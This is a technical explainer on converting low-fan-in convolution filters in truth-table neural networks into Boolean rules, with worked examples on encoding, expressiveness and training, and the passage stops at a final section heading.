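# Converting low-fan-in convolution filters into truth tables and Boolean rules

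## Background: filters, Boolean functions and rule models

A convolution filter is a small set of numerical weights that a neural network applies to successive parts of its input. Image-recognition networks consist largely of such filters, and in an ordinary network the only complete description of a filter is its list of weights, from which a person can learn very little. If a filter reads only a few inputs and each is either 0 or 1, a program can try every possible input, store the outputs in a table, and rewrite the table as a logical rule made of ANDs joined by ORs. Truth-table networks consist entirely of filters that can be converted this way. Their designers, most of them at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, want a model that trains like a neural network and that people can then read as a list of rules.

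### What a convolution filter computes

*A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes convolution as sliding a kernel, which is a small grid of weights, across the input. At each position, the program multiplies each weight by the input value beneath it and adds up the products. The part of the input beneath the kernel is the patch, and the distance between consecutive positions is the stride. With no padding at the ends, a kernel of length k and stride s produces ⌊(L − k)/s⌋ + 1 outputs from an input of length L, one for each position. The weights stay the same, so the same calculation applies to every patch.

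*Convolutional Neural Networks*, Broderick's slides for an MIT course, gives an example small enough to compute by hand. The input is the bit string 0011101000, the weights are −1, 1 and −1, and the filter adds a constant of 1 (the bias) to each sum. The first patch, 001, gives 0 + 0 − 1 + 1 = 0. The second, 011, gives 0 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. With a stride of 1, the full output is 0, 1, 0, 1, −1, 2, 0, 1. Broderick then sets the negative values to zero, as many networks do. Replacing that operation with a step function, which returns 1 for any sum above zero and 0 otherwise, changes the output to 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1.

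The ten bits contain eight patches, one for each possible three-bit pattern. The filter's outputs on this string therefore determine its output on any binary input of any length.

| x₀ | x₁ | x₂ | Weighted sum plus bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
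| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### From a table to a formula and a rule

A Boolean function takes n bits and returns one bit. Its truth table lists the output for each of the 2ⁿ possible input patterns. Once the table exists, the filter's weights are no longer needed. Doubling all the weights and the bias, for example, would not change any output in the table.

The formula needs one more term. A literal is a variable or its negation, such as x₁ or NOT x₀. The table has four rows with output 1, and a direct transcription would give four ANDs of three literals each. Merging neighbouring rows shortens this to

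(NOT x₀ AND x₁) OR (NOT x₀ AND NOT x₂) OR (x₁ AND NOT x₂).

That is a disjunctive normal form, or DNF: an OR of terms, each of which is an AND of literals. The conjunctive normal form, or CNF, of the same function swaps the two connectives:

(NOT x₀ OR x₁) AND (NOT x₀ OR NOT x₂) AND (x₁ OR NOT x₂).

DNF suits a human reader because any one true term makes the output 1. CNF is the usual input for automated reasoning programs. Here, both forms give 1 exactly when at least two of the three literals NOT x₀, x₁ and NOT x₂ are true.

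Replacing the formula's variables with the named features of one patch turns it into a rule. Suppose the input is four yes-or-no facts about a loan applicant, in this order: past default, employed, renting, over 34. The first patch gives the rule "at least two of: no past default, employed, not renting", which a loan officer might have written. The second patch gives "at least two of: not employed, renting, not over 34". This looks like a strange reason to lend money, but the filter has to apply the same formula to every patch. A rule set of this kind attaches a weight to each rule, adds up the weights of the rules that hold, and compares the total with a threshold. If the second rule has a negative weight, it counts against the applicant, which makes reasonable sense. Even so, sliding a filter over a spreadsheet is awkward because, unlike neighbouring pixels in a picture, neighbouring columns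 may be next to each other only by accident.

### Why an ordinary filter has no usable table

Each additional input bit doubles the number of rows in a truth table. In *Exposing Hardware Building Blocks to Machine Learning Frameworks*, Akhauri (2019) considered a neuron with three inputs and one output, each a 16-bit number. The neuron reads 48 bits, and its table would take up about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ bits of storage. A 3×3 filter over a single channel of 16-bit pixels reads 144 bits. Channels are parallel views of the same input, like the red, green and blue layers of a photograph. Deeper in a network, there are usually many channels, one for each filter in the previous layer. In *Truth Table Net*, Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues give the general number of operations as 2 to the power q × k × k × C, for a k×k kernel that reads C channels with q bits per value.

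Making every value binary sets q to 1, but this alone does not make the table small enough to be practical. A 2×2 kernel over 32 binary channels has 128 input bits, so its table has 2¹²⁸ rows, or roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸. Benamira, Guérand and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Scalable, Interpretable, Verifiable & Differentiable Logic Gate Convolutional Neural Network Architecture* that, for the same reason, binary neural networks, whose weights and signals are all single bits, do not in general yield truth tables.

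The papers' own design uses truth-table filters (called Learning Truth Table blocks in the papers), which have few inputs, binary inputs and binary outputs. The small number of input bits, the fan-in n, keeps the table short. Binary inputs make the list of patterns finite and let a literal stand for a plain fact. Binary outputs make the table a Boolean function and give the next layer its binary inputs. The weights and intermediate sums inside the filter can still be ordinary real numbers, which is the main difference from a binary neural network.

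The conditions apply to each filter separately, and the whole network is still far too large to enumerate. For example, a 28×28 black-and-white image can take 2⁷⁸⁴ forms. A truth-table network provides a complete table for each part and a known way of combining the parts.

### Global and exact

The conversion is meant to make the model's interpretability both global and exact. Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026), in *TT-Sparse*, call interpretability global when a single set of rules governs the model's behaviour on all inputs, and exact when the rules reproduce the model's output instead of approximating it. A decision tree has both properties because the tree is the model.

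Many explanation tools for neural networks provide something weaker, an explanation of one prediction at a time. Under the first loan rule, an applicant with no past default, a job and no rent to pay meets all three conditions, although the rule requires only two. A tool that changes one fact at a time will find no effect from any of them, and may report that none of the three mattered. For a second applicant, who differs only in renting, the same tool will report that the job and the clean record were each decisive. Both reports are correct for their own applicant, but a bank could not use them to work out the decision for a third applicant, as it can with the formula.

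An explanation can also be global and inexact. A common approach is to train a small decision tree to imitate a network and then measure fidelity, the share of inputs on which the two agree. At 95 per cent fidelity, the tree misdescribes the network on one input in twenty, and a reader who has only the tree cannot tell which. Soegeng and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin's 2019 argument that, where possible, one should use a transparent model rather than explain an opaque one. Truth-table networks are an attempt to follow that advice while keeping gradient-based training.

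Exactness means only that the rules match the network, so a network that discriminates converts into rules that discriminate. It does not guarantee that anyone can understand the rules. Benamira and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 paper that their network, like a linear model or a shallow decision tree, is interpretable only if its input features are.

### From lookup tables to readable rules

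Networks of small lookup tables began as a way to study how much a machine can learn if it can only memorise, not as a project in transparency. *Learning and Memorization* (Chatterjee, 2018) describes layers of these tables, each with k binary inputs picked at random from the previous layer. The tables are filled by counting, without gradient descent. For each of the 2ᵏ input patterns, a table outputs the label that most often accompanied that pattern in the training data, with ties broken at random.

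Chatterjee tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using black-and-white pixels and asking only whether a digit lies in 0–4 or 5–9. The best accuracy on unseen images was 0.90, with k = 12 inputs per table, against 0.98 for a conventional convolutional network. At k = 16 the network reproduced its training data perfectly but scored 0.66 on new images, the same as at k = 2. Limiting fan-in can thus help a network generalise, as well as keeping its tables short. On a similar two-way version of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the method reached 0.63 and a convolutional network 0.71. Benamira and colleagues later wrote in *Truth Table Net* that Chatterjee's method "did not scale beyond MNIST". This overlooks the CIFAR-10 experiments, although the scores there are weak evidence against the claim.

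In *LogicNets*, Umuroglu, Akhauri and colleagues (2020) at the chip maker Xilinx brought gradient descent to this approach. They wanted fast networks on FPGAs, programmable chips whose basic elements are small lookup tables. They trained networks in the usual way, but connected each neuron to only a few others and quantised the signals, rounding them to a few bits. They then ran each neuron on all its possible inputs and stored the results in a table, so the complexity of the computation inside the neuron adds no hardware. In one example, the weights and normalisation constants need 320 bits, while the table needs 64. The resulting circuits produced an output in under 15 nanoseconds.

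An earlier system, NullaNet, also turned neurons into tables but left them densely connected. Its tables were too large to fill completely, so it sampled them, and the result only approximated the network. Umuroglu and colleagues made the conversion lossless by restricting fan-in before training. Relaxing this restriction would take far more hardware, since they estimate that a neuron with 32 input bits would occupy close to a hundred million of the chip's six-input tables.

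Akhauri had already noted in the thesis that a convolution filter can be viewed as a truth table. In *Truth-Table Net*, Benamira, Peyrin and Kuen-Yew (2022) built an architecture, TTnet, around such filters. They wanted to prove that no small change to an image can alter the network's answer. A general-purpose solver can decide this if the network translates into a compact logical formula. In the abstract, they list exact rule extraction as one of several possible extensions.

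A year later, Benamira, Guérand and colleagues (2023) took up that extension with TT-rules, in *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables*. They moved from images to tabular data on income, credit, health and criminal justice, where the inputs have names and a formula can be written as a sentence. They also added methods for shortening the rules and reducing their number, and applied the framework to DNA datasets with more than 20,000 features.

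TT-Sparse, which Soegeng and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, drops the sliding kernel. Each node learns which k features to use as inputs, so column order no longer matters and no formula has to apply to several patches. But each node is a single weighted sum followed by a step function, so it cannot represent some Boolean functions, the simplest being XOR (exactly one of two inputs is true). The paper reports results on 28 datasets. All its authors are affiliated with Implicant, a company that sells applications of the method. They also belong to the Nanyang group that produced TTnet and TT-rules, so most of the evidence about truth-table networks comes from people with a stake in them.

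All of this group's rule-extraction work converts filters in much the same order. A designer first chooses a filter small enough to enumerate and turns the data into bits, so that age becomes one or more questions such as "over 34?". Training adjusts real-valued weights by gradient descent, with a workaround for the step function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. A program then runs each trained filter on all 2ⁿ input patterns to build a truth table, and the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a minimisation method from the 1950s, reduces the table to a short formula. Feature names replace the variables, and the network's last layer supplies the rules' weights. Further steps shorten rules that are still too long to read, chiefly by leaving the output unspecified for patterns that cannot occur, such as a person being born in two countries, or that never occurred in the training data. The last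 step is to compare the shortened rules with the network, because the two may disagree on patterns that were absent from training but appear later.

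## Designing a filter small enough to enumerate

### Counting the inputs

A designer fixes a filter's fan-in before training begins. In 2022, Benamira and colleagues gave the formula for a square kernel over binary channels:

n = k²c/g

Here k is the kernel's width, c is the number of channels and g is the number of groups. An ordinary convolution has one group, so every filter reads all the channels. A grouped convolution splits the channels into g equal sets, and each filter reads only one set, which divides its fan-in by g.

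In their example, a 2×2 kernel over 32 channels has 128 inputs. Splitting the channels into 16 groups leaves each filter with two channels, or 8 inputs, so its table has 256 rows. A one-dimensional kernel covers k inputs per channel instead of k², so the formula becomes n = kc/g. A kernel of length 5 over 4 channels reads 20 bits and needs 1,048,576 rows. Using two groups reduces this to 10 bits and 1,024 rows.

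The 2022 paper mostly used n ≤ 9 inputs, or at most 512 rows, which is just enough for a 3×3 patch of a single channel. In their 2024 paper, Benamira and colleagues raised the limit to 16 inputs, or 65,536 rows. Filling a table of that size takes less than a millisecond on an ordinary PC. At that rate 24 inputs would take about a quarter of a second, and Benamira's team also trained some image networks with n = 24. Simplifying and reading the formulas therefore limit n more than enumeration does. The algorithm that shortens the formulas guarantees the shortest result only up to 12 inputs, and people reading the formulas would want fewer still. The nodes that Soegeng and colleagues analyse in TT-Sparse have two to six inputs.

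A limit of 16 inputs forces a choice between width and depth. A filter can read a 4×4 patch of one channel, a 2×2 patch of four channels, or a single position in sixteen channels. For their largest image networks, Benamira and colleagues used both wide, shallow filters and narrow, deep ones in the same layer, then shuffled the outputs so that a further set of filters could combine them. Without such mixing, grouping seriously limits the network, because a filter cannot respond to a combination of two features in different groups. The same problem arises with tabular data, where choosing the columns for each filter becomes part of the preparation or training.

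When two layers of 3×3 filters are stacked, each output of the second layer depends on a 5×5 area of the original image, whose 25 pixels have more than 33 million possible patterns. The conversion avoids a table of that size by treating each layer separately. A second-layer filter takes nine bits as input, all of them outputs of first-layer filters, so its table still has 512 rows. However, its formula is written in terms of those outputs, so a reader has to substitute the first layer's formulas to express it in terms of pixels.

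### Real numbers inside, bits outside

The table does not depend on how the filter computes its output. Umuroglu and colleagues concluded in LogicNets that once the numbers of input and output bits are fixed, a designer can add any component that makes training easier. Real-valued weights are one such component, because gradient descent trains them by making small changes.

The filter can have only a few input bits, because each extra bit doubles the size of the truth table. LogicNets allows several bits per signal, so a neuron with six two-bit inputs has a fan-in of 12 bits. With one bit per signal, a table of the same size would cover twelve separate inputs, each of which can become a literal in a rule.

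In a binary neural network the weights are restricted as well, usually to −1 and +1. A neuron with these weights can only count how many of its inputs match a fixed pattern and compare the count with a threshold, so every function it computes has the form "at least t of these n literals". The loan rule in the background section ("at least two of: no past default, employed, not renting") has this form. The rule "x₀ OR (x₁ AND NOT x₂)" does not, because x₀ counts for more than the other two inputs, but a filter with real weights can compute it using weights of 2, 1 and −1 and a bias of −0.5. With three inputs and a free choice of threshold, weights of ±1 yield 26 different functions, including the two constant ones, while real weights yield 104.

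The two kinds of network also call for different conversions to logic. The neurons of a binary network usually have too many inputs for a full truth table, so converters rewrite each neuron as an inequality and then encode the inequality in clauses. Benamira and colleagues illustrate how large these encodings can get with x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ ≤ 3. They list five published encodings, which range from four clauses to more than twenty, all with helper variables. But the truth table shows that only one of the eight input patterns violates the inequality (x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1), so the inequality is equivalent to a single clause, NOT x₁ OR x₂ OR NOT x₃. With a hundred inputs, the table would be too large to write out, and the general encodings would be the only option.

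### The parts of the filter

Between its binary input and its binary output, a truth-table filter has four parts:

convolution → nonlinearity → second convolution → step function

The first convolution computes several weighted sums of the patch, each with its own weights. The nonlinearity is typically ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The second convolution combines the results into one number, and the step function turns that number into a bit. The number of intermediate sums per output, which Benamira and colleagues call the amplification, was 8 in their 2022 design and is 4 in the example below.

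The second convolution increases the fan-in if it reads more than one position. In the 2022 design it reads only one, so the patch stays as wide as the first kernel. Reading two neighbouring positions would widen the patch by one. In general, a first kernel of width k₁ and a second of width k₂ give a patch of width k₁ + k₂ − 1, and the fan-in formula should use this width rather than k₁.

Benamira and colleagues give the weights of a small one-dimensional filter with k₁ = 3 and k₂ = 2, so it takes four input bits. The four kernels in its first convolution are (10, −1, 3), (6, −5, 4), (4, 4, −3) and (4, 4, 3). For the input 0001, the kernels cover 000 at the first position, so all the sums are zero. At the second position they cover 001, which gives 3, 4, −3 and 3, and ReLU leaves 3, 4, 0 and 3. The second convolution multiplies these four numbers by −5, 4, 0 and 0. The products add up to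 −15 + 16 = 1, so the step function returns 1.

None of the other fifteen patterns gives a positive total. The filter's formula is therefore

NOT x₀ AND NOT x₁ AND NOT x₂ AND x₃,

and twenty weights have turned into four literals. The input 0000 is a borderline case, because its total is exactly zero. The printed table gives it the output 0, which is a convention, and the program that builds the table has to follow the same convention as the network or the two will disagree on that pattern.

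This filter did not need its internal nonlinearity, because the single weighted sum −x₀ − x₁ − x₂ + x₃, followed by a step, computes the same function. An internal nonlinearity is needed only for functions that cannot be computed this way.

### What one weighted sum cannot compute

The simplest of these is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose weights u and v and a bias t computed it for inputs (a, b), giving 1 exactly when ua + vb + t > 0. The input (0, 0) must give 0, so t ≤ 0. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) must give 1, so u + t > 0 and v + t > 0. Adding the last two gives u + v + 2t > 0, hence u + v + t > −t ≥ 0. But u + v + t is the total for (1, 1), which would then also give 1 where XOR requires 0, so no such weights exist.

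A function is linearly separable if one weighted sum and a threshold can compute it. Yang (2025), in *XOR, perceptron, and Multi-layer Neural Networks*, explains that a perceptron, the classic single-layer unit, is essentially a linear classifier, so it can handle AND and OR but not XOR. According to *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of online course notes, this result helped bring on the slump in AI funding that lasted from about 1969 to 1986.

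A second convolution alone would not solve the problem, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. With ReLU in between, two intermediate sums are enough:

XOR(a, b) = step(ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a))

| a | b | ReLU(a − b) | ReLU(b − a) | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

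Some ordinary rules, like XOR, cannot be expressed as a threshold on a single weighted sum. One example is "(employed AND no past default) OR (owns a home AND has a guarantor)". Among applicants who meet exactly two of the four conditions, the rule accepts one who is employed and has no past default, and another who owns a home and has a guarantor. It rejects one who is employed and owns a home, and another who has no past default and has a guarantor. The two accepted applicants together meet each condition once, and so do the two rejected ones, so any weighted sum gives both pairs the same combined total. That total would have to be positive for the accepted pair and zero or negative for the rejected pair, which is impossible.

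Mathematicians have counted the functions that one threshold can express. The figures below are from *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

| Inputs n | All Boolean functions | Linearly separable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 40.6% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 94,572 | 0.002% |
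| 6 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 15,028,134 | less than one in a trillion |

With two inputs, every Boolean function except XOR and its negation is linearly separable. With six, separable functions are a tiny fraction of the total. That fraction probably exaggerates how much is lost by limiting a filter to separable functions, because most Boolean functions of six inputs have no pattern a person could describe and are useless to a designer who wants readable rules. The practical loss depends on how often real data require a nonseparable function, which can't be determined by counting functions.

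### Four kinds of node

The designs differ in what they train before producing a table. Soegeng and colleagues compare their own node with two others. A differentiable weightless network trains the table's entries directly. In a differentiable logic gate network, each node learns a probability for every possible Boolean function of its inputs and ends up with one function. The table below adds the two-layer filter, with eight intermediate sums and a second kernel of width 1. Its count excludes biases and normalisation constants.

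| Node | Trainable numbers | At n = 4 | At n = 9 | Functions it can express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold (TT-Sparse) | n + 1 | 5 | 10 | linearly separable only |
| Two-layer filter (TTnet) | 8n + 8 | 40 | 80 | also non-separable ones; all of them only with enough intermediate sums |
| Free lookup table | 2ⁿ | 16 | 512 | all |
| Choice among all gates | 2 to the power 2ⁿ | 65,536 | about 10¹⁵⁴ | all |

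The last approach is practical only for very small gates. Two inputs give 16 candidate functions, but five give more than four billion.

A free lookup table needs much less computation than the two-layer filter, and up to n = 5 it also has fewer trainable numbers. But each entry is trained separately, so examples of one pattern need not affect the output for any other. For example, one dataset in the TT-Sparse paper contains income data for 48,842 people. If a node with 16 inputs reads each person's record once, at least a quarter of its table's 65,536 entries have no examples. In a weighted sum, each weight affects half of all patterns, so training also shapes the filter's output for patterns that never occurred, though that output may not be accurate.

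Soegeng and colleagues give two further reasons for preferring a weighted sum. If training swaps two inputs of a lookup table, the learned entries no longer fit, whereas each weight in a sum can move with its input. Removing an input from a sum only requires setting its weight to zero, while removing one from a table requires making one half of the entries equal the other half. Both points matter in TT-Sparse because the network changes its nodes' inputs during training. For the same reason, each node keeps a weight and a selection score for every feature in the dataset until its inputs are settled, and the figure of n + 1 covers only the inputs it finally uses.

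The two-layer filter can represent more functions than the threshold but fewer than the free table. According to Yang's slides, one hidden layer is enough to represent an approximation of any function, but this does not guarantee that a network will learn it. Representation also requires enough intermediate sums. A filter with 16 inputs and eight intermediate sums has 136 weights. At 32 bits each, these take up 4,352 bits, so there are at most 2⁴³⁵² different filters, compared with 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ Boolean functions of 16 inputs. Such a filter therefore cannot represent the great majority of possible tables, but it can represent XOR and the four-condition loan rule.

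The TT-Sparse paper is inconsistent about which functions its nodes can express. Its introduction describes truth-table nodes as "capable of representing any Boolean function over their inputs". That is true of a free lookup table, since every Boolean function has a truth table, but according to the paper's limitations section, TT-Sparse's own node can express only linearly separable functions.

The restriction applies to each node, not to the whole network. If two nodes compute "a AND NOT b" and "b AND NOT a" and the final layer gives them equal weight, the effect is the same as one XOR rule. Both versions use four literals. The loan rule can also be split between two nodes, but the match is imperfect because an applicant who satisfies both halves receives the weight twice, rather than once as under the single rule.

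### Does the limit matter on real data?

Soegeng and colleagues tested this in an appendix by building a more expressive node. It passes the k selected inputs through a hidden layer of 2ᵏ ReLU units and adds the ordinary weighted sum to the result, so it can express everything the standard node can. They first trained single nodes of both kinds on all 256 Boolean functions of three inputs. The expressive node fitted all of them, while the standard node fitted only the 104 separable functions (40.6 per cent), so training found every function the standard node can express.

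The standard node did better than the expressive node on 24 of 27 tabular datasets, in a comparison that used a full search over settings and five random seeds. On average, the expressive node's AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) was 0.013 lower on the 14 two-class datasets and 0.002 lower on the six with more classes. Its R² (the share of variation that a model accounts for) was 0.024 lower on the seven regression datasets. Its rule sets averaged 43 literals longer with two classes and 21 longer with more, but 37 shorter for regression.

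The expressive node can compute everything the standard node can, so a lack of expressive power cannot explain its lower scores. Soegeng and colleagues conclude that the restriction acts as regularisation, which keeps the nodes from fitting chance patterns in the training data. This is plausible, but the expressive node may instead be harder to train, and the comparison does not distinguish between the two explanations. The result also does not show that the data contain no XOR-like patterns, because the standard network had many nodes and a final layer to combine them, so it could build such a pattern from several simple rules. The result does support the narrower claim that giving each node more expressive power is unlikely to help in a network of this kind on tabular data.

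On images, by contrast, networks with the extra layer were more accurate. Benamira and colleagues trained the same image networks without the extra layer and with amplifications of 4 and 8. In one of the two networks they tried, an amplification of 8 raised accuracy from 92.4 to 95.8 per cent on the MNIST digits, and from 28.1 to 47.1 per cent on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained these networks with heavy added noise, which helps to explain the low scores on photographs. The extra layer adds weights as well as a nonlinearity, so part of the gain may come from size alone. Still, the gain appeared in every configuration they tested, and the extra layer does not lengthen the truth table.

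## Preparing the data, choosing each filter's inputs and training

### Turning columns into bits

Truth-table filters take binary inputs, so features such as age, income and job title must first be converted into yes-or-no questions. These questions appear as literals in the finished rules, so the encoding determines which conditions a rule can contain.

One-hot coding, the usual method for categories, creates one bit per possible value. A "country of birth" column with 40 countries becomes 40 bits, exactly one of which is 1 for each person. The literals are easy to read ("born in Mexico" or its negation), but the dataset gains many columns. In the hospital diabetes dataset that Benamira and colleagues used for TT-rules, 38 categorical columns become 291 bits. One-hot coding also works for whole numbers, though it discards their order. For a breast-cancer dataset, Benamira and colleagues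 gave each integer value its own bit. On a scale from 1 to 10, the condition "above 6" then takes an OR of four literals.

Thermometer coding preserves the order of a column's values. In TT-Sparse, Soegeng and colleagues place b thresholds in each continuous column at evenly spaced quantiles, so that roughly equal numbers of training examples fall between them. Each threshold produces a bit that is 1 if the value lies above it. For ten applicants aged 21, 24, 28, 32, 36, 40, 44, 50, 58 and 66, four thresholds split the ages into five pairs. Putting each threshold halfway between the ages on either side of it gives 26, 34, 42 and 54.

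| Age | Over 26 | Over 34 | Over 42 | Over 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 or under | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 27–34 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 35–42 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 43–54 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 55 or over | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two of these literals can express a range. For example, "over 26 AND NOT over 42" holds from 27 to 42. But applicants aged 35 and 42 have identical bits, so no rule can distinguish them by age. The thresholds are fixed before training, so if the risk of default changes at 38, the closest available cutoffs are 34 and 42.

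Soegeng's team lists this as a limitation. More thresholds reduce the problem. In their tests, performance levelled off beyond seven bits per column, but they tried only four to six bits when tuning their main models. The cut-offs also come from the training data rather than from professional practice. Their example model for heart disease contains the literal "cholesterol < 167.63", which a cardiologist is unlikely to recognise as a meaningful boundary.

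TT-rules instead learns its thresholds. A continuous column first passes through batch normalisation, which subtracts the mean μ, divides by the standard deviation v, multiplies by a trainable number γ and adds another, β. A step function then returns 1 if the result is positive. For positive γ, this happens exactly when

x > μ − βv/γ.

With a mean age of 40, a standard deviation of 12, γ = 1 and β = 0.5, the threshold is 40 − 6 = 34, so the literal is "over 34". A negative γ would reverse the comparison to "under". Gradient descent adjusts γ and β along with the other weights, which moves the threshold towards a useful value. According to Benamira and colleagues, the condition "more than 11 years of education" in one of their income models arose this way.

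A learned threshold splits a column only once, so a range requires a second copy of the column. The threshold also shifts slightly during training, because μ and v come from the current batch of 128 examples. After training, the TT-rules team recomputes both on the whole training set, which gives the final cut-off that appears in the rule.

### Neighbouring columns

A sliding filter combines only columns in the same patch, so the arbitrary column order of a table severely restricts what it can compute. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the TT-rules network slides a kernel of length 5 over 100 bits with a stride of 5, giving 20 non-overlapping patches. Only 200 of the 4,950 possible pairs of bits, about 4 per cent, share a patch. If "married" and "over 34" fall in different patches, no filter can compute "married AND over 34". The final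 layer cannot make up for this, because it only adds up the filters' outputs.

As a remedy, Benamira and colleagues (2022) proposed appending P randomly shuffled copies of all the columns to the original table and sliding the filters over the whole length. With the kernel and stride used for Adult, the chance that a given pair of bits shares a patch at least once rises to about 22 per cent with five shuffles and about 36 per cent with ten. For a given set of three bits, the chance after ten shuffles is still just over 1 per cent.

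The method was tested on four datasets, including Compas, which contains criminal-justice records for predicting reoffending. The table gives accuracy first, then complexity. Complexity here means the total number of conditions in all the rules, before any are simplified using don't-care patterns or removed because they are similar.

| Dataset | No shuffles | P = 5 | P = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 83.4%; 47 | 84.6%; 909 | 84.4%; 2,156 |
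| Compas | 66.4%; 343 | 65.5%; 6,118 | 66.1%; 15,541 |
| Breast cancer | 96.4%; 1,098 | 95.7%; 5,222 | 97.1%; 10,467 |
| Diabetes | 56.7%; 568 | 57.0%; 7,834 | 57.4%; 21,644 |

Accuracy improved convincingly only on Adult. The gains on breast cancer and diabetes are no larger than the variation between training runs, and accuracy on Compas fell. Ten shuffles also made the rule sets 10 to 46 times as complex. Random shuffling produces many combinations of columns, few of them useful, and every filter that remains after training adds rules.

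The TT-rules paper does not mention column order, but Benamira and colleagues evidently used random shuffles, with a different number for each dataset. Their accuracy and complexity figures before simplification match this experiment's for Adult with five shuffles, Compas with none and diabetes with ten. Two features may therefore appear in the same rule partly because a shuffle happened to put them together, and a combination's absence from the rules is no evidence that it is unimportant. The problem is worst with very wide tables. For a gene-expression dataset with 23,689 columns, the kernel length and stride were both 8, so any one ordering groups each gene with at most seven others.

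### Learning which columns to read

TT-Sparse avoids the problem by selecting each node's k columns from the whole table during training. Each node has a score and a weight for every column. The score determines whether the node uses the column, and the weight determines how a selected column affects the node's output.

In the forward pass, when the network computes a prediction, each node keeps the k columns with the highest scores and ignores the rest. A small change in a score usually leaves the same k columns in place, so the prediction stays the same and the gradient doesn't show which scores to raise.

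For the backward pass, which computes how each number should change, Soegeng and colleagues replace the hard selection with a smooth one. Column i, with score sᵢ, gets a selection level between 0 and 1:

πᵢ = σ(sᵢ/τ + c), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

The temperature τ controls how gradual the selection is. The constant c is the same for all columns of a node, and the program chooses it so that the πᵢ add up to k. The sum increases with c, so the program can find c by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. In a test with 100 scores and k = 10, the error fell below 0.001 within 15 halvings.

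The formula solves an optimisation problem. Soegeng's team maximises Σπᵢsᵢ plus τ times the entropy of each πᵢ, with the levels πᵢ constrained to total k. Without the entropy term, the k highest scores would get 1 and the others 0. Entropy is greatest at one half, so adding it favours intermediate values. Setting the derivative to zero gives πᵢ = σ((sᵢ − λ)/τ), the formula above with c = −λ/τ. Here λ is the cut-off score at which a column gets a level of one half, with higher scores getting more and lower scores less.

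Suppose a node must choose three of five columns, A to E. Dividing their scores by τ = 0.05 gives −44, 6, 8, 28 and 200. Setting c = −7 makes the levels add up to 3 and puts the cut-off at a score of 0.35, halfway between B and C.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −2.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 10 |
| Hard selection | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| π at τ = 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
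| π at τ = 1 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

At τ = 0.05, only B and C are in real competition. Write dᵢ for πᵢ(1 − πᵢ), which is about 0.197 for B and C and practically zero for the others. The derivative of one level with respect to any score is

∂πᵢ/∂sⱼ = (1/τ) · dᵢ · (δᵢⱼ − dⱼ/Σd),

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Raising C's score by 0.01 therefore raises its level by about 0.02 and lowers B's by the same amount, so the total stays at 3.

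Now suppose that, for some training example, B and C are both 1, their weights are 2 and 0.5, and the loss falls by one unit for each unit added to the node's total. B would contribute more than C, but the node isn't currently using it. The gradients on the scores are −2.95 for B and +2.95 for C. One step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.02 changes the scores to about 0.36 for B and 0.34 for C. B now has the higher score, so the node uses it instead of C from the next forward pass.

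B's weight had also been training before the swap. The gradient on each weight is multiplied by the column's selection level, so B received 27 per cent of a full update even while the node was not using it. A column just below the cut-off therefore already has a partly trained weight when the node starts using it.

The temperature τ has to suit the gaps between scores. At τ = 0.001, the lowest value Soegeng's team tried, the levels for B and C are 0 and 1 to more than 20 decimal places, and the gradient that would swap them disappears. The team acknowledges that training depends on the initial choice of τ.

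An earlier design gives each node k slots and selects a column for each slot separately. The same column can then fill two slots, which wastes an input, and the network needs k times as many scores. A single ranking per node prevents duplicates, and Soegeng and colleagues report better predictions with it across their 28 datasets. They also compared their smooth selection with two published alternatives, one of which needed 316 times as much memory, while the other added random noise to the gradients.

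### Training through a step function

The step function at the end of each filter causes the same difficulty as the hard selection. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the weights receive no gradient even when the output is wrong.

The standard workaround is the straight-through estimator, which both TTnet and TT-Sparse use. The forward pass applies the real step function. The backward pass uses a slope of 1 for the step, so the gradient passes through unchanged. Suppose a filter has two active inputs and a total of 0.2, so it outputs 1. The gradient at its output is 0.5, meaning that a lower output would reduce the loss, and the learning rate is 0.1. The bias and the weights of the two active inputs each fall by 0.05, which lowers the total to 0.05. A second update of the same size lowers it to −0.10, and the output changes to 0.

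This gradient is not the true derivative of anything the network computes, so following it may not reduce the loss. However, the approximation affects only the search for good weights. The forward pass uses actual bits and step functions throughout, so the researchers measure the accuracy of the same network that they later convert into tables. A network trained with soft values in its forward pass could lose accuracy when those values are rounded after training.

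### The final layer and single-feature rules

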